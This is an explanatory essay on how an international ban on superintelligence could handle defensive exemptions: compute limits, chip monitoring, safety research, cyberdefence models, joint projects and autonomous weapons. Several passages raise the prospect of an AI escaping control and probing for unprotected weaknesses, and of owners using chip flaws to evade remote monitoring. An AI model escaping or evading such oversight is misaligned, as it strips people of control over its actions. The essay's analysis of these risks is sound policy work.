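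A country that never joined the ban would not be breaking a promise by building superintelligence, but its project would still endanger everyone. That danger is a better reason to stop it than a broken promise would be, so the ban's members could reasonably use the milder forms of sabotage if talks failed. The ban would not make a missile strike on a nuclear power any less dangerous. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over what looks like harmless research, although they think either might if its rival were visibly about to gain a decisive advantage.

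How often the question arose would depend on how governments saw the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that countries will break a treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force, because their militaries want the dangerous capabilities. Katzke and Futerman expect little need for enforcement, because a government that understood the danger would gain nothing by cheating. Either could be right in the moratorium model, depending on the value of C.

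### Where governments stand

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. The security review his administration set up in August for advanced models is voluntary for companies, and its terms were still unclear in September, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

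The Chinese reaction was hostile too. The state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI, and the foreign ministry urged people to drop "fear-mongering and confrontation", according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*. The newspaper's complaint had some basis, because Amodei also asked Washington to crack down on distillation. A plan that keeps China permanently in second place is not a mutual ban, and China's government has little reason to treat it as one. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, suggests talking less about the Chinese threat and more about what both countries stand to lose.

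In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks. This would fall short of a ban, because a government confident of controlling a superintelligence could sign the compact and keep building one. It would probably say it was doing so in self-defence.

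## Which defensive work should a ban on dangerous AI allow?

A ban on superintelligence has to stop work long before anyone builds it, because nobody can predict which AI system will be too capable. Some of that work is defensive. Researchers learning how to control powerful AI need powerful AI to study, and the model best at finding flaws in a hospital's software could help people repair it or break into it.

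The most detailed draft of such a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so their draft would limit the computing used to train a model.

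### Counting operations

Developers train a model by running arithmetic operations on data. Under the draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Anyone planning to use between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to show inspectors the code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese officials at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

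The limits work only if inspectors know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed, would need about a week for 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24. The same arithmetic gives the times for larger clusters:

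| Cluster | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could therefore exceed the limit within hours. A useful model would take longer, because the government would also have to prepare data and correct mistakes, but other countries would probably still need to respond quickly. If governments destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, anyone breaking the ban might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the chips are so useful for permitted work.

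They rely on close monitoring instead. A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters before it left. A country suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to send them. But every member of an executive council would have to consent to that decision, and the council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Each would have to depend on the inspectors already in the other's declared facilities and on its own spies.

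The draft has no general exception for self-defence. It treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's reasons. The 1946 atomic plan would similarly have made a national uranium mine illegal whatever its purpose. The other parties could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. A laboratory would therefore need written permission before starting defensive work above the limits.

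### What a limit on computing can tell an inspector

The number of operations in a training run measures its size, but not what the model is for. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) looks for ways to tell civilian AI from military AI and finds computing the most promising of AI's basic ingredients to monitor. But he notes that computers set aside for climate models can also run simulations for military planners. A limit on computing separates defence from attack only where the protective model is small and the dangerous one is large, which is true of a program that reads X-rays but not of one that finds software flaws.

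The amount of computing used to train a model is also becoming a worse guide to how capable it is. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were ahead of every earlier model. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He added that rules applying only above 10^26 had failed to cover the break-in at Hugging Face, and that Anthropic now wanted the threshold lowered to 10^25.

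The draft's limit of 10^24 is lower still, so it would catch models of that size today. How long this would last depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would fit under the limit in about four years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the fall is about sixfold each year, which shortens this to two and a half years.

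A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a far higher rate, at which the limit would last about 13 months. One commenter objected that the result depended on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers had used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily match those models with much less computing.

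Even the middle estimate is a serious problem for the exemption for small clusters. After three years of sixfold improvement a year, 16 unmonitored H100s could produce the equivalent of today's 10^26 FLOP model in about 11 months. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. But a few people with ordinary computers can work on an algorithm, and inspectors would find them much harder to detect than a data centre.

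When Anthropic published its figures, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that they were very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring chips. Another LessWrong user replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. If they require much more than today's models used, a limit on computing could still keep a small secret project from reaching them, though perhaps for less time than the limit's designers had hoped.

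Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that the measure leaves out the second stage, in which models learn by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his best example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on an index of ability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

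Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, resident auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. These would make the danger easier to judge, but a test of a finished model comes too late if the model should never have existed. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* concludes that limits on computing remain useful even though they are becoming less reliable. Inspectors can apply them before training begins, which is a good reason to keep such a limit in a ban and lower it as algorithms improve.

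### Building defences first

Some people would rather protect society against dangerous AI than try to stop anyone from building it. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the best-known case for this in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He wants inventors to concentrate on technologies that favour the defender, such as vaccines, air filters that remove germs, and software that is hard to hack. If protection is cheap and widely available, people don't have to give a government or company enormous power to decide who is dangerous.

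Scher and colleagues support such defensive work but don't think it can replace a ban. They say some AI-assisted weapons, possibly including biological weapons, may be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may strike before the defences are ready. AI might one day repair all the software that runs power stations and hospitals, but it could probably attack that software before the repairs were finished. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had foreseen or prepared for.

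The risk that attackers will be ready before defences are is also a reason to start building defences now. The other two arguments are harder to answer with better filters and vaccines, particularly if the attacker is an AI that has escaped control and can look for whatever its makers forgot to protect. A ban would make such an AI less likely to exist, but bans can fail, and a country with good defences would then be better off than one without them.

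The two approaches are less opposed than they look. In January 2025 Buterin suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two in an emergency. The draft would permit and encourage AI research for particular uses, such as discovering drugs. Air filters and vaccines need no exemption because, like gas masks, they protect people without bringing a country closer to a superintelligence. The difficult cases are those in which the defenders want a powerful general-purpose model for themselves.

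### Safety research that needs powerful models

Research into making AI safe has the strongest case for an exemption, because the ban could not end without it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems.

Their draft is vague about how researchers would do this. Its article on research forbids work that would significantly improve general-purpose AI, with no exception for safety work. Studying an existing model to find out why it lies would be allowed, because it doesn't make the model more capable. A new way of training models to be honest is a harder case. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. Safety was one of their main motives, but the method later helped turn raw language models into popular products such as ChatGPT.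 Under the draft, officials would have to add a method like this to the approved list before anyone could try it in a training run of more than 10^22 operations.

A separate article allows the agreement's technical body to authorise exceptions for "safety evaluations" and other work it considers safe, even above 10^24 operations. The United States and China could each veto an exception. As rivals, each should block an exception that favours the other, but they could still agree to one that puts everybody else at risk by permitting the kind of model the ban is meant to prevent.

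The best reason to allow safety research on more capable models is Amodei's argument that weak models teach researchers little about dangerous ones. Companies also hope that AI will soon do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think relying on this would be an irresponsible gamble, because an AI that isn't yet aligned may not help, and one capable enough to solve the problem may already be dangerous. Researchers who want to prepare for mirror bacteria face the same difficulty.

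Inspectors would have trouble telling safety research from other research, as companies' voluntary measures show. In November 2026 Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that the company decides for itself which work qualifies.

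Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that a company record every job its chips run, including who ran it, on which model and with what data, so that auditors can sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. They think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. An error of that size could still hide a whole research programme. Anthropic's safety work, for example, used 6 per cent of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

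Auditors may also be unable to show outsiders their evidence. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR unusually close access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but a rival government would have to take them on trust. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in weapons inspections.

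Inspectors could check a limit on the size of a safety laboratory's cluster more easily than the purpose of its experiments, because they can count chips without judging anyone's intentions. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly limits the size of the reaction vessels at a permitted facility. Researchers with 1,000 H100s could examine existing models in detail. They could use the full 10^23 operations allowed for further training in a little over a day, but would need about three years to reach 10^26. This exemption would cover a good deal of useful work and leave its holder reasonably far from breakout, as long as the research restrictions held. Each new model trained above the limit would bring the holder closer to breakout, so permission to train such models should wait until researchers have run out of useful questions about existing ones.

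However, existing models have also become a problem. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, they thought it was not obvious that current AI could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could worry mainly about training. Infobae reports that Claude has led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development since August 2026. A laboratory allowed to run such a model for safety research could also use it to develop better training methods. Inspectors would therefore have to check what the model was doing as well as how many chips it used.

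### Finding flaws before attackers do

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave vetted security teams access to models that are unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that the people who maintain important programs could repair them before criminals had anything as good. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

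These programmes resemble the Wassenaar exemptions for people who repair software, except that a company decides who qualifies. They protect far more people than just the vetted teams, because everyone who uses a program benefits when its makers fix it. But attackers can exploit each flaw until every user has installed the repair, and a hospital may take months to do so.

The owner's consent is again the best test of whether the work is defensive. A company running the model on its own computers can record which programs a customer examines and require proof that the customer owns them or has permission. The company would struggle to enforce this if customers had their own copies of the model, so an exemption should let them use a model but not possess it. The exemption should also cover defenders in every country that has joined the ban. If American banks could use the model and Chinese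 banks couldn't, China would have good reason to see the work as preparation for an attack.

A mutual ban would greatly reduce the need for defensive models stronger than the existing ones. If nobody may train more capable models, attackers' models stop improving too, and defenders have time to repair the flaws that existing models find. A country that suspected a rival of cheating might still want a stronger model. But a model that is excellent at finding flaws is usually excellent at programming in general, which makes it useful for building more advanced AI. The country would be matching the capability it suspected its rival of having, with all the risks of a model above the limit.

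It could also help its owner evade the ban. Inspectors would rely on cameras, sensors and software inside the chips, and Scher and colleagues expect that today's chips contain flaws that would let an owner escape remote monitoring. Finding and repairing those flaws, with both American and Chinese experts watching, would be one of the most valuable uses of a cyberdefence exemption. Using existing models for this would bring nobody noticeably closer to a superintelligence, but leaving the flaws in place might.

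### One project for everybody

If national projects are too dangerous, governments could set up a single joint project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay under a limit on computing power.

Such a project would remove the fear that a rival was about to get ahead, if the rival belonged to it. Compliance would be fairly easy to check in one respect, because any large training run outside the project would be a violation. The project's staff would also know what the most dangerous AI looked like, which would help them recognise cheating. The Acheson–Lilienthal report made a similar case for an international atomic agency.

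However, AI is harder than uranium to keep under joint control, because a finished model is a file. A country that seized one copy would have the whole model, and a spy might carry a copy out on a few discs. Dividing the project among several countries, as the 1946 plan would have divided its plants, would create more places from which the model could leak. Even if nothing leaked, the joint project would carry the same risk of losing control of the AI as a national one, except that no competitor would be hurrying it.

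Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as a substitute for a ban, because an international body would know no more than anyone else about aligning a superintelligence. They do list a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting their ban. Putting the ban first seems right, because a project that starts building before anybody knows how to control the result would protect countries from one another but not from the AI.

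A joint laboratory that only tested models would be much safer. Under the draft, the technical body could examine models trained within the limits to see whether the limits needed changing. Its officials would test the models at monitored sites, and no government would get access to another country's models. This is threat research in the narrow sense, since the testers would study models that already existed. A host country that seized the laboratory would gain little if the laboratory held only permitted models and a small number of chips.

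For larger sites, Scher and colleagues mention several ways to make seizure less rewarding. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's clusters. Chips could also stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their licences. Either measure would lengthen the breakout time considerably if it worked. But a government that could switch off its rival's chips might be tempted to do so in an unrelated quarrel. This would also affect hospitals and businesses, which would be using many of the same chips.

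### Weapons that shoot down weapons

Militaries already use AI for defence. A warship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so its guns can find, track and fire at the missile without waiting for a sailor to approve each shot. These guns are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has switched them on. A treaty against such weapons need not involve superintelligence, but it faces a similar problem in deciding what to allow for defence.

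Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use. The directive exempts from this review systems that defend staffed bases or crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they fire at objects rather than people and a human operator supervises them and can step in. The directive's other rules still apply, including the requirement that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

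This exemption protects soldiers and sailors who could not defend themselves in time, and similar systems protect cities from rockets. It comes close to permitting only protective measures, because a gun that fires at incoming missiles does nothing until someone launches one. Such systems can still kill people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which are meant to stop missiles and hostile aircraft, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Operators may trust the computer when they have only a few seconds to overrule it.

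The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a wider exemption. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Armies could therefore keep predictable systems that target only objects, such as missile defences, under certain conditions.

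Weapons aimed at objects often endanger people too. A drone that searches for tanks will probably kill the crew of any tank it hits, and it may mistake a tractor for a tank. It is also as useful to an invader as to a defender. An exemption for weapons that intercept incoming missiles, shells and drones would separate defence from attack much better than one for all weapons aimed at objects. A country facing a larger army would object that it needs tank-hunting drones too, and Russia's neighbours made a similar argument about mines when they gave up the ban on them.

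Neither exemption would be easy to check. An inspector can see that a gun is bolted to a ship, has a radar for tracking missiles and carries ammunition made to destroy them. But the list of things it may fire at is in its software, which its owner can change in minutes and will not want to show to foreign inspectors. Inspecting a small drone would reveal even less, because the same hardware might be used to recognise either tanks or people. A country could therefore break out of the ban almost immediately with many of these weapons. The consequences would be terrible for the people attacked, but other countries would have time to respond, which they might not after a breakout to superintelligence. A treaty on autonomous weapons can therefore tolerate more uncertainty. Limits on where an interceptor may operate and how far it can shoot would help, since observers could check them without reading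 its code.

Governments had a chance to begin writing such rules in Geneva in November 2026, when the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for a binding agreement by the end of the year. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting formal negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The month before, 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

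On 21 November, the delegates agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be binding. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference said the work would help to settle which weapons to ban and which to regulate, so one of their main decisions now is how wide any defensive exemption should be. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block the result. The states that make the most advanced autonomous weapons are therefore in a strong position to demand an exemption that covers the weapons they already want.
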